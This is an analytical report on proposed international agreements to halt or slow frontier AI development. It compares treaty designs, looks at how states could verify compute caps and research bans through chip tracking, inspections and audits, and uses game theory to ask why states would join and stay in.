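Limits on chips become less effective if researchers keep finding ways to train AI with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that continued, even home computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous, and the authorities would have to monitor them too. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were. They therefore propose restricting research, although they call this "controversial and normally a bad idea".

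Article VIII covers research into better methods of training general-purpose AI, methods of spreading a training run over many small sites where inspectors might miss it, better designs for AI chips, and better ways to manufacture them. Specialists from the member countries would decide which of this research could continue under supervision and which had to stop. Countries would have to prevent anyone from doing, teaching, publishing or funding the forbidden research.

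Much AI research would be exempt. The draft encourages work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and specialised robots, as long as it does not make AI more capable in general. Writing better prompts for an existing model would not count as a new training method. The restrictions would most affect the technical staff of the leading AI companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are around 5,000 of them, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and many of them work close enough to the forbidden topics to need advice on what they may do.

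It would be hard to separate useful applications from general progress. A reader of Plan A, which would also slow the development of better algorithms, imagined an Indian company publishing training data meant to make its chatbot more pleasant to use. The Indian regulator, known to be lenient, approves it. Academics abroad then suspect that the model has also become smarter, although the standard tests do not show it. They write to an American agency already dealing with complaints about Europe and Brazil. Officials applying Article VIII would face cases like this constantly, and either a strict or a lenient decision could do harm.

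The precedents are mixed. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. Courts have not settled whether this violates the right to free speech, because the government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that had planned to reveal the secret of the hydrogen bomb. The United States also restricted cryptography as if it were a weapon, but relaxed those rules in 1996. The 1975 Asilomar conference is more encouraging, because biologists there voluntarily agreed not to carry out certain dangerous experiments with DNA. However, they gave up only a small part of their field, while Article VIII would end the main work of several large companies.

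Scher and colleagues hope that the restrictions will have a negligible effect outside AI, but the ban on improving chip manufacturing makes this doubtful. Chipmakers use many of the same processes for AI chips and phone processors, so a factory could hardly improve one without improving the other. If officials applied the ban strictly, people could still buy new phones, but their chips would stop getting better. This would be a gradual version of the general slowdown in computing that Gwern examined in 2012, and its cost would grow with every year the agreement lasted.

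### Three other designs

The biggest difference between Miotti's 2023 treaty and the 2025 draft is that Miotti's would also forbid people to use finished models above its cap. According to MIRI, by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, starting with GPT-4. If the ban covered existing models, developers would have to withdraw all of these, because each took more than ten times the compute allowed by a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. The public would lose services it already uses, but the treaty would also address models that are dangerous to run, which the 2025 draft largely leaves aside.

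Scher and colleagues want to stop the advance of AI, while Plan A, in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), would slow it. *AI 2040* calls Plan A "the least bad plan we currently know of." In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not intervened. One of the plan's writers told Axios that the dangerous part of AI development should take perhaps a decade instead of one year.

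According to Astral Codex Ten, whose author helped write the scenario, the mutual inspections would cover both new and existing chips, and the monitoring technology would take a year or two to prepare. From the early 2030s, the existing companies would train stronger models, and the United States and China would raise the shared ceiling at the same time and rate. Everyone in the world could use the results. Other countries would have a role between observer and voting member, and would receive data centres and a share of the wealth in return for following the rules.

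The two countries would pause in the mid-2030s, once AI had reached the level of the most gifted humans. They would keep these systems in sealed data centres and put vast numbers of copies to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend. If all went well, they would be confident enough by about 2040 to give AI some of the powers of government and then to build superintelligence.

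Plan A caps what a model can do. In principle this is more sensible than capping FLOP, because ability is what makes a model dangerous. But developers cannot be sure how capable a model will be until they have trained it, which is why Scher and colleagues chose FLOP. The countries would have to increase training in small steps, test as they went, and agree on what each test showed. In the scenario, the two presidents settle some of the limits by telephone, and one reader objected that governments usually reach such agreements through much slower procedures.

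The two plans take almost opposite approaches to research. Plan A would require companies to publish their methods, so that they gained little by racing to find new ones. Most progress would then come from larger training runs, which inspectors can control more easily than ideas. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* supports this because people could learn which methods are frightening and stop using them. But anyone could also use a published method to improve open models that have already been released, and governments could not make people forget a method that turned out to be dangerous.

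An agreement to halt AI-chip production could have the shortest text, because it would not need training thresholds or a list of approved methods. Almost everything would depend on how the parties defined an AI chip. Scher and colleagues see no sharp line between AI chips and others. Today's AI chips are easy to recognise by their large high-bandwidth memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying tables of numbers, but a manufacturer could design new ones to fall just outside any definition. The 2025 draft partly avoids this problem by measuring the total computing power of a cluster, whatever its chips are called. Scher and colleagues regard a production halt as a fallback in case governments cannot track new chips or stop smugglers. They would prefer to avoid it, because the world would lose all the harmless uses of those chips and a halt would still require factory inspections.

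| Design | Forbids | Permits | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 draft agreement | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP; large unmonitored clusters; research towards superintelligence | Use of existing models; smaller training runs; production of tracked chips | How to handle models that are dangerous to run; when to lift the limits |
| 2023 draft treaty | Training above a falling cap; use of models above the cap | Training and use of smaller models | How fast the cap should fall |
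| Plan A | AI above a shared ceiling; large clusters outside audited sites | Stronger models as the ceiling rises; production of tracked chips | How to measure ability reliably; how long the final pause lasts |
| AI-chip production halt | New AI chips | Any training or inference on existing chips; research on algorithms | What counts as an AI chip; what people may do with the old ones |

### How the halt would begin and end

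Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept all fifteen articles at once, and they sketch one possible route. The United States and China would start by promising not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on targets such as power grids and hospitals, and by beginning to track chips. Next, they would exchange confidential yearly reports on their most powerful systems and warn each other before large training runs. The agreement would take effect only after they had negotiated limits and tried out inspections. But the first two stages would not slow anyone down, and chipmakers would meanwhile keep adding to the stock of chips that inspectors would later have to account for.

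The draft is much vaguer about how the halt would end. Article XV makes its duration unlimited, and no article contains a test for lifting the limits. Only the accompanying paper gives possible conditions, which include several years of success in alignment research, a consensus that its methods work, strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project to develop AI further. Scher and colleagues think all this could take decades.

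Researchers may never be able to meet those conditions. They would have to show that their methods would work on a superintelligence, even though the agreement would keep them from building anything close to one. Even if they succeeded, governments might not agree on what to do next. One of Plan A's writers imagined a world in 2040 that had dismantled its AI hardware and learned to live without it, while talks on how to restart AI safely dragged on with no prospect of success.

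Under the draft, the Executive Council would decide whether to end the halt. It could raise a threshold or amend the agreement whenever both members consented, and the conference every three years would give them a regular occasion to discuss it. This does not make a decision to end the halt likely, because either country could keep it going by refusing consent, and the one that expected to lose a renewed race would have a strong reason to refuse.

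The other country could then withdraw, but only after giving a year's notice and surrendering or disabling its large AI clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A reader of the draft called these terms undercooked and doubted that any superpower would accept them. Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice, noting that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

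Astral Codex Ten argues a long halt would probably collapse before anyone agreed to end it. Russia and the United States kept their main nuclear arms treaties going for decades, but the last of them expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Plan A is therefore meant to finish the important work within a decade or two, with help from AI. Scher and colleagues call a similar idea an irresponsible gamble, because the first systems capable of helping might be too weak to solve the problem or too untrustworthy to work on it. The two sides disagree about whether it is more dangerous to build AI as capable as the best human researchers or to rely on an agreement lasting for decades without such AI.

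If a halt collapsed, the world could be worse off than before it started. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a 2026 LessWrong post, points out that a badly designed pause can use up political support and let chips accumulate, so that AI advances even faster once the limits are gone. This is a serious weakness in any training cap that does not limit chip production. The 2025 draft partly addresses it by letting the council limit yearly chip output.

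Under Plan A, someone would still have to decide when to stop waiting, by declaring the AI systems fully aligned. A mistake in that decision would be worse than raising a threshold too early. A council could lower the threshold again if it noticed its mistake in time, but under Plan A governments would already have given AI the final say over the use of nuclear weapons.

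## How could states check that the others comply?

Each party to the agreement would want evidence that its rivals were keeping to the limits, and gathering that evidence is called verification. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists many things verification could cover, from the safety tests a developer has run to the size and speed of the developer's hardware. To verify a restriction on compute, inspectors would have to check that factories make no forbidden chips, locate the chips already sold, look for large undeclared data centres, and establish what permitted chips are doing. They could start counting and finding hardware with existing methods. Determining what a working chip is calculating is much harder, and most of the tools for it are unfinished.

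### Checking the factories

So few factories can make AI chips that governments could station inspectors in all the known ones. One method in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) is to visit chip factories and check how many chips they produce and whether those chips follow the rules. Inspectors would need access but no new technology. They could compare the number of wafers entering a plant with the number of chips leaving it, and take some chips apart to see what they can do. Contract chipmakers could help because, as Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, they see much of each customer's design before making the chips.

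A general chip halt would be the easiest to check, because inspectors can easily tell a working factory from an idle one. Under an AI-chip production halt, the same machines would keep making processors for phones and cars, and inspectors would have to detect a small diversion within a large legal output. Suppose that SMIC, the Chinese contract chipmaker, produces 45,000 advanced wafers a month and can get 50 working AI processors from each. If it diverted 1 per cent of these wafers, it could make 270,000 AI processors a year. Huawei puts two in each of its leading chips, so this would be enough for 135,000 chips, which would fill a data centre about as powerful as the one at Horinger.

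Inspectors could catch some violations by also counting high-bandwidth memory, which few products other than AI chips use. Officials would still have to agree on which designs count as AI chips, and intelligence agencies would have to watch for undeclared factories. A secret factory is unlikely while only a few firms can make and service the machines inside it, but it would become more likely if China learned to build those machines itself.

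### Locating chips already sold

Inspectors could find most existing chips by asking the owners where they are. Inspectors could then count the chips in each declared data centre, compare the total with sales records, and install cameras to check that none leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that governments could start these checks immediately if they granted each other access.

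Remote tracking would need fewer visits. A trusted server sends a signal to a chip and measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives after five milliseconds must have come from within about 500 kilometres of the server. Network delays can make the chip seem further away than it is, but not nearer. The chip proves its identity with a secret digital key. Anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else, so Scher and Thiergart think that chips will probably need better protection against tampering.

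In an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, discussed a comparison of five types of method for tracking AI chips. He and two colleagues asked whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed signals met all four conditions. Video inspections, satellite positioning and inventory software did not meet the security condition. The researchers also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, in which physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals. They still recommend inspections for following up suspicious cases.

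Chipmakers have been more positive about tracking in private than in public. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a way to check where exported AI chips are. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. On about 1 December, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign companies that rent out its chips to use location-verification software, so that American officials can audit them. IANS's *Nvidia tightens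 checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported the new rule two days before Nvidia's chief executive was due to testify in the Senate about export controls.

Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* collects checks that the United States could introduce within about a year to help enforce export controls. They are meant to catch smugglers and need only make smuggling riskier and more expensive, whereas checks under a treaty would have to work against governments. A government that wanted to hide chips could assign its best engineers to defeat the tracking system, or keep the chips switched off and report them lost. Inspectors would then know that some chips were missing but not where they were.

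### Searching for undeclared data centres

Satellite images can show a large data centre's construction site, power lines and cooling equipment, and thermal images can show whether the equipment is running. These images are enough to detect a site and roughly estimate its size. But Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger, based on such images, has far too wide a range to show whether 10,000 chips have gone missing.

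The smaller a site is, the harder it is to detect from its electricity use. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws as much power as a small city, but 1,000 draw only about one megawatt, less than many factories and ordinary data centres. Sixteen, the most the 2025 draft would let people keep unmonitored, use about as much as 16 American homes. Someone could also run many small sites as one system, since developers are learning to train models across several locations.

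Scher and Thiergart recommend both tracking chips from the factory and searching for secret data centres, but they would rely more on tracking. Searching is useful because it doesn't require the other side's permission. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute on their own. Arms control treaties have long protected this kind of spying. Scher notes that from SALT I in 1972 to New START, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, allowed each other to watch from satellites and promised not to interfere.

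### How much the missing chips could do

Plan A estimates that inspectors could track down 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. They would find most of these in giant data centres and trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The remaining 1.5 per cent could still matter if it amounts to enough chips.

The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If 1.5 per cent were missing, that would be 300,000 chips' worth. If somebody gathered them in one place and used them efficiently, with each doing 10¹⁵ useful FLOP a second, together they would do 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP a second. They would pass the 2025 draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP within an hour and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a little under four days. At a more ordinary level of efficiency, reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take about ten days.

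| Share missing from 20 million | H100-equivalents missing | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 300,000 | 56 minutes | 4 days |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 14 hours | 58 days |
| 0.005% | 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years |

These times assume the efficient rate and a single well-connected cluster. Chips scattered over many hiding places would be slower, and perhaps useless for a very large run. But 1,000 chips are easy to keep together. Inspectors would have to account for more than 99.995 per cent of the stock to be sure that fewer than 1,000 were missing.

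The same percentage also means more missing chips as the stock grows. If Nvidia's output in 2026 raises the total to 43 million, 1.5 per cent will be 645,000 chips, and inspectors would have to find 99.3 per cent of the total to keep the number missing at 300,000.

Inspectors probably could not reach even 98.5 per cent without China's full cooperation. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the user, as Feldgoise explained to Tavenner, so the chipmaker's customer records may not show where it ended up. Epoch AI estimates that the smuggled chips in China alone amount to 660,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than 3 per cent of the stock at the end of 2025. Even if inspectors found every legally sold chip, they would have to find more than half of the smuggled ones to reach 98.5 per cent. Beijing could probably help, because many of these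 chips must be in Chinese companies' data centres, but nobody else has a list that inspectors could use if Beijing wanted to hide them.

Plan A can tolerate more missing chips than a strict cap could. Plan A calculates that a government secretly training AI on 1.5 per cent of the chips would need more than a decade to get a decisive advantage, and the monitored companies would be improving their own AI during that time. Under a permanent halt there would be no such competition, and the owner of 300,000 hidden chips might have the most powerful AI project in the world.

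Plan A estimates that someone without AI chips would need 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers to train one leading model, and a rough calculation supports this. If there are about 8 billion such devices, that is 400 to 800 million. To match Grok 4's training run in 100 days, each would have to contribute around 10¹¹ useful FLOP a second, perhaps a tenth of a recent phone's theoretical maximum. Slow connections and limited memory could plausibly waste the other nine-tenths, and might waste more.

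Nobody could recruit hundreds of millions of devices in secret. But the 2025 draft's cap is only a five-hundredth of Grok 4's training compute, so by the same calculation about a million devices might be enough to exceed it. That is still far beyond anything people have done with phones. According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest training run over scattered hardware has reached about 0.1 per cent of the leading scale, and it used AI chips. If the leading scale means Grok 4's, that run used about half the compute the draft allows. Plan A expects phones and computers to become a concern later, when the world has about twice as much consumer hardware as now. At current rates that would happen in the mid-2030s. Governments could then limit production or require chips that are unsuitable for training AI.

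### What permitted chips are doing

Even if inspectors found every chip, enforcing a training cap would require them to tell forbidden training from permitted use without trusting the owner. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute. They thought this could change within a few years if governments made a serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including rapid algorithmic progress and easy training across many small sites.

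One approach resembles financial auditing. The owner keeps a record of everything its chips have done, and inspectors re-run a random sample of the jobs to see whether they get the same results. Then they check whether the unexplained chip-hours could add up to a forbidden training run. A small sample can be enough. If inspectors re-run 1 per cent of the jobs, an owner who falsified the records of 100 jobs would have a 37 per cent chance of escaping notice. With 1,000 falsified records, the chance would fall to about 1 in 23,000.

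The calculation is sound only if the record covers every job and the inspectors know what each job is for. The inspectors would also need computers that both sides trusted. The owner would worry that these might leak its secrets, and the inspectors would worry that the owner had rigged them. Harack and colleagues propose using a data centre that both sides check. Scher and Thiergart think this would be hard to achieve.

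Another approach would make training impractical instead of trying to recognise it. Chips that train a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a chatbot only sends out its answers. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. An outside link carrying 10 megabytes a second could send thousands of pages of text each second, but would need more than a day to send one full set of adjustments to a model with a trillion settings. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the software. The main uncertainty is how far researchers will reduce the data that separate groups need to exchange, which is one reason the 2025 draft would restrict research into scattered training.

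Engineers could also attach a tamper-resistant processor to each AI chip to check the chip's work against the owner's records. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that one such device would take less than two years to design and test, and that owners could fit it to existing chips. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* outlines a system of add-on checks for use between rival states. The paper is a working draft that invites experts to point out mistakes, so the system is still some way from being something a government could buy. Kokotajlo, one of Plan A's writers, told Rodriguez and Cox that the first hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and that verification would add between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. For a $35 billion site like New Carlisle, that would be $35 million to $350 million.

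Some people think much simpler methods would be enough. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, published by AI Frontiers, argues that inspectors who worked beside the staff, questioned them and examined the hardware would make a secret training run extremely difficult. Scher and Thiergart agree that access can often replace technology. The disagreement is mostly about how much access governments would grant. An inspector who could read all the code would need few special devices, but neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other's officials read the code of its best AI companies.

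In November 2026, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposed that American AI companies log all their computing work, classify it, and publish the share used to make AI more capable. An outside auditor would check the figures. Dean and Larsen, who also co-wrote Plan A, consider the basic version too easy to cheat, but estimate that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 per cent. That would be accurate enough to help slow down an industry but not to enforce a strict cap, because 6 per cent of Google's 5 million H100-equivalents is 300,000 chips.

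### Why a complete ban is easier to check

If nobody may run AI chips at all, inspectors do not have to judge whether a cluster is training a model or answering questions, because running it is a violation either way. Owners have no current work to keep secret. Inspectors can cut the power, seal the racks or watch a machine crush the chips. Smuggling also becomes easier to notice, because there is no longer a legal trade to hide shipments in.

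| Restriction | What inspectors have to establish | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training cap | Where every sizeable cluster is and what it is computing | Hidden chips; training that looks like permitted work |
| AI-chip production halt | That working factories make no AI chips | Small diversions; chips designed to fall outside the definition |
| AI-compute shutdown | That known AI chips are off or destroyed and that no others are running | Hidden chips |
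| General chip halt | That advanced factories are idle | Undeclared factories |

A production halt and a general chip halt would leave existing chips in use, but inspectors would need to monitor them only if the agreement also capped training. An AI-compute shutdown would make inspection simpler and remove the need for most of the unfinished verification technology, though inspectors would still have to find undeclared chips. Each mistake would also be more serious under a shutdown, because no legal cluster could compete with a hidden one.

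### Checking limits on research

The 2025 draft would also forbid some research, which is harder to find than hardware. In June 2026, Scher, who led the work on that draft, published a catalogue of 28 ways to check compliance with such a ban. Eight are for discovering secret projects, twelve for watching known AI organisations, five for checking the use of monitored chips, and three for stopping dangerous methods and models from spreading. They include whistleblower rewards, search warrants, lie detectors and sting operations.

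Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the most effective ways to detect secret projects. One model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For known organisations, Scher favours software that reads their code and monitors what people ask their AI models to do, passing only suspicious cases to a human. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar methods in any training on large monitored clusters. This would stop a cheat from using those clusters to exploit the results of secret research, though it would not stop the research itself.

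Several of the other ideas are weak, as Scher admits. Scientists have not established that lie detectors are reliable for screening staff. Chips that run only approved models would work like the digital locks on music and films, which have a poor record. The software that reads code could be tricked, or could itself be an AI that people have reason to distrust.

The greatest difficulty is that research needs little hardware. Scher cites a study of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had created about half of those methods with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. The draft would let anyone keep 16 unmonitored. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually want more chips, which would increase its risk of discovery.

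Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut total effort on leading AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. He calls this speculative, and the estimate depends on people doing the research. If AI does it instead, a secret project will need hardware but hardly any staff who could report it. Whistleblowers may therefore be most useful in the first years of an agreement.

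### Lessons from nuclear and chemical weapons

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mainly counts nuclear material. States declare how much uranium and plutonium they have and where it is, and inspectors compare the declarations with their own measurements. Inspectors also use seals and cameras to check whether anyone has moved the material. They aim to detect it if about 8 kilograms of plutonium goes missing, roughly enough for one bomb.

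This system worked well for checking declared activities but was bad at detecting undeclared ones. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites and reported no diversion, while Iraq was secretly running a large programme to enrich uranium, some of it in nearby buildings. The IAEA did better in North Korea in 1992, when chemical analysis suggested that the country had produced more plutonium than it admitted. In 1997 the agency's members agreed on a voluntary additional protocol that lets inspectors visit more places and collect dust and soil, in which a few particles can reveal a hidden plant.

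The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires states to destroy their chemical weapons. Its inspectors watched members destroy about 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents. The United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023, sixteen years after the original deadline. The convention is the best precedent for an AI-compute shutdown, because inspectors confirmed that rival powers had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared.

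Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention could not confirm that every member had declared everything. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, but international investigators concluded that its forces used the nerve agent sarin again in 2017. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017, but according to the British government, Russian agents used an undeclared nerve agent in Salisbury a few months later. The convention allows any member to demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which may not refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever used this power.

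Chips are easier to count than uranium or nerve agents. They are whole units with serial numbers, and a few known factories make nearly all of them. They are also easy to destroy safely, whereas the United States took decades to burn or neutralise its nerve agents. If production stopped, hidden chips would wear out within years or perhaps a couple of decades, but hidden plutonium would remain usable for thousands of years.

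Undeclared chips would be harder to find than undeclared nuclear material. A chip that is switched off gives out no heat or radiation and leaves no detectable dust. Chips also have many legal uses, and a state that gives them up loses income and influence. By contrast, the United States and Russia had little military use for their old chemical weapons by the 1990s, and the weapons were dangerous to store. The chemical weapons treaty therefore shows that rivals can verify destruction, but it is weaker evidence that they would agree to destroy something they badly wanted to keep.

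### Secrecy and surveillance

Governments and companies would worry about what inspectors might learn, because a data centre may hold a company's most valuable models, its customers' records or military plans. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security trade-off: the access that lets a state prove its compliance can also make it less secure. To reduce the problem, they propose using devices that check only narrow facts, such as whether a job matches its declared description, and keeping AI hardware away from sensitive sites where possible. These devices are still in development, so states that signed an agreement soon would have to accept either more intrusive inspections or less certainty that others were complying.

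Even tracking a chip's location has met this objection. Hoefer, in *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that it would create new security weaknesses and impose large costs on trustworthy American companies. He prefers vetting customers, watching resellers and monitoring cloud services. China's government has questioned whether Nvidia's chips are secure, and Nvidia fears that foreign customers will stop trusting them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* replies that locating a chip by timing a signal requires neither a hidden way into the chip nor a switch to disable it. That addresses the technical concern, but a customer may still object to a chip that sends its location to a foreign government.

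The most heated argument is about ordinary people's privacy. Critics have called Plan A a global panopticon. In reply, Astral Codex Ten compares the plan's chip rules to US regulation of addictive medicines such as Xanax, which requires factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections while most other people hardly notice. It estimates that chipmaking would go from an averagely regulated industry to one of the most regulated 5 per cent. It adds that the Trump administration introduced several similar rules in January 2026 for certain chips sold to China, including identity checks on the buyers and their customers, and that almost nobody complained.

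This is a good answer to objections about counting chips. It is much less persuasive about checking how they are used, because Plan A's monitoring equipment would copy the data going in and out of AI data centres. A critic of the AI Futures Project points out that governments could then read nearly everything people ask AI to do. Plan A includes some protection, since companies would not store conversations on certain consumer services. But the strictest protection would cover only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, while up to 100 billion would go without it. The critic also sees nothing in the plan that would force either government to keep its promise.

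Kokotajlo replied that the alternatives would be worse. If AI development continues in secret, a few companies or officials could end up with the same power and less public scrutiny, whereas Plan A would spread leading AI across more companies and countries. He added that the plan would still work if far more conversations were fully protected. Astral Codex Ten argues that people have already lost much of this privacy, since OpenAI staff debated whether to report a Canadian user to the police months before he killed eight people. Despite these replies, a government could still keep the monitoring equipment and drop the safeguards.

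Kokotajlo conceded that only Plan S, his group's name for stopping AI development altogether, could seriously be considered less frightening in this respect. Without AI services, governments would have no conversations with AI to read. But they would still have to look for secret projects, and Scher's methods for that include intercepting researchers' communications and searching their homes and computers. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Governments would watch far fewer people than if they monitored everyone who uses AI, but those people would have much less privacy.

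## Why would states join, and what would keep them in?

A government has reason to join an agreement restricting compute if it would be better off with everyone restrained than with everyone racing to build advanced AI, and reason to stay only if breaking the agreement would leave it worse off than keeping it. Both judgements depend on how dangerous the government thinks advanced AI is and how soon its rivals could respond to a breach.

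### When restraint pays

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose two rival states each decide whether to restrain their AI projects or race, and both think racing is safe. The payoffs below are invented, and each pair lists State A's first.

| Racing is safe | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

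A gets one point more by racing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 2 points each, although each would get 3 if neither raced.

Now suppose that if either state races, there is a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which each loses 20 points. This lowers each state's expected payoff by 2 points in every outcome where at least one of them races.

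| Racing carries a 10% risk | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| A races | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A now prefers to restrain if B does, because 3 is better than 2. If B races, A still prefers to race, because 0 is better than −1. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them can leave and catch a hare alone.

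With these numbers, a state gains by breaking the deal if the risk is below 5 per cent, and by keeping it if the risk is higher and the other state keeps it too. If a government counts the catastrophe as a loss of 100 points instead of 20, the threshold falls to 1 per cent. Two governments could therefore read the same evidence and have different incentives, because only one regards extinction as far worse than defeat.

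A government that fears AI also needs some confidence that its rival will hold back. If the risk is 10 per cent, A does better to hold back only if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. At 20 per cent, a one-in-four chance that B will hold back is enough. Good verification would help by raising A's confidence. But if A puts the risk at 10 per cent and B puts it at 1 per cent, B will race whatever happens, and A, knowing this, will race too. Both governments therefore have to be worried, and each has to know that the other is. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt.

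Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is already a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from the premise of those who want the United States to race, which is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. But a machine that could defeat a superpower could also destroy its owner if it escaped control, and rivals might go to war to stop anyone from finishing it. Even if the owner kept control, the few people in charge of it could dominate their own country. Anyone who accepts the case for racing should therefore prefer mutual restraint, provided the other side can prove it is complying.

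This is a good reply to people who expect a sudden, decisive leap. It is less persuasive to a government that expects steady gains, because Katzke and Futerman themselves say that rivals could then keep pace and nobody would get a decisive advantage. Such a government might keep building AI for ordinary commercial and military reasons, and would see itself in the position shown in the first table.

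The two tables also assume that the rivals are equally strong. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let one state lead the other and assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. They ask how bad the catastrophe would have to seem, compared with the benefit of winning safely, for each state to prefer a pause. Both race if it seems mild, and both pause without a treaty if it seems terrible. The cases in between are a stag hunt and a lopsided game in which the leader pauses out of caution while the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake. The lopsided game is a worry for the United States, which leads China by months and has several times as much compute.

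In this model, states can sustain a pause more easily when the loser of a race would not lose everything, and less easily when they are confident that superintelligence can be built. The rapid AI progress of 2026 could therefore push governments toward a pause or away from one, since it makes superintelligence look both more dangerous and more achievable. The 15 per cent figure is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. Two of the paper's seven writers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

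A similar threshold appears in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Each round, two players who both develop unsafely get 2 points each, while two who are both careful get 1 each. The winner of the race also gets a prize. Ignoring risk, two careless players have a higher expected score than two careful ones, by a ratio of 68 to 59. But carelessness builds up a risk of losing everything, and once that risk can reach about 13 per cent, two careful players do better overall. A player still scores more in any single round by being careless, which is why the players would need an agreement.

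Even in a prisoner's dilemma, rivals can keep holding back if they face the same choice every year. In the first table, a state that cheats gains 1 point this year and loses 1 in every later year, once its rival races too. The United States and the Soviet Union could rely on this reasoning in arms control because no single year's cheating would have settled the contest. The reasoning fails if a short lead in AI would settle the contest for good.

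### Treaties that enforce themselves

There is no world government to make states keep their promises. The economist Scott Barrett concluded in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that a treaty has to enforce itself, meaning that each member must do better by staying in than by leaving. The members must also be willing to carry out the punishments they threaten. If punishing a state for leaving would hurt them more than ignoring it, a state that wants to leave won't believe the threat.

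A simple version of his model shows how hard this is. Suppose a country that cleans up its pollution loses 3.5 points and gives every country, itself included, 1 point. If three countries did this, each would gain 3 points and lose 3.5, so they wouldn't do it. If four did, each would gain 4 and come out 0.5 ahead. If one of the four left, the other three would stop too, so all four stay. But a fifth country has no reason to join, because it would lose 3.5 points to add 1 to the benefits it already gets. The treaty is stable with four members, even if 200 countries would all be far better off if every one of them joined.

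Preventing superintelligence may be more like eradicating smallpox than cutting pollution. Barrett points out that smallpox could come back as long as it survived in a single country, so each country had good reason to finish vaccinating if the others did. If one AI project anywhere could endanger everyone, as Scher and colleagues believe, a country gains nothing by free-riding on the restraint of others. But the comparison fails in one respect, because a great many governments want powerful AI, while few wanted to keep smallpox.

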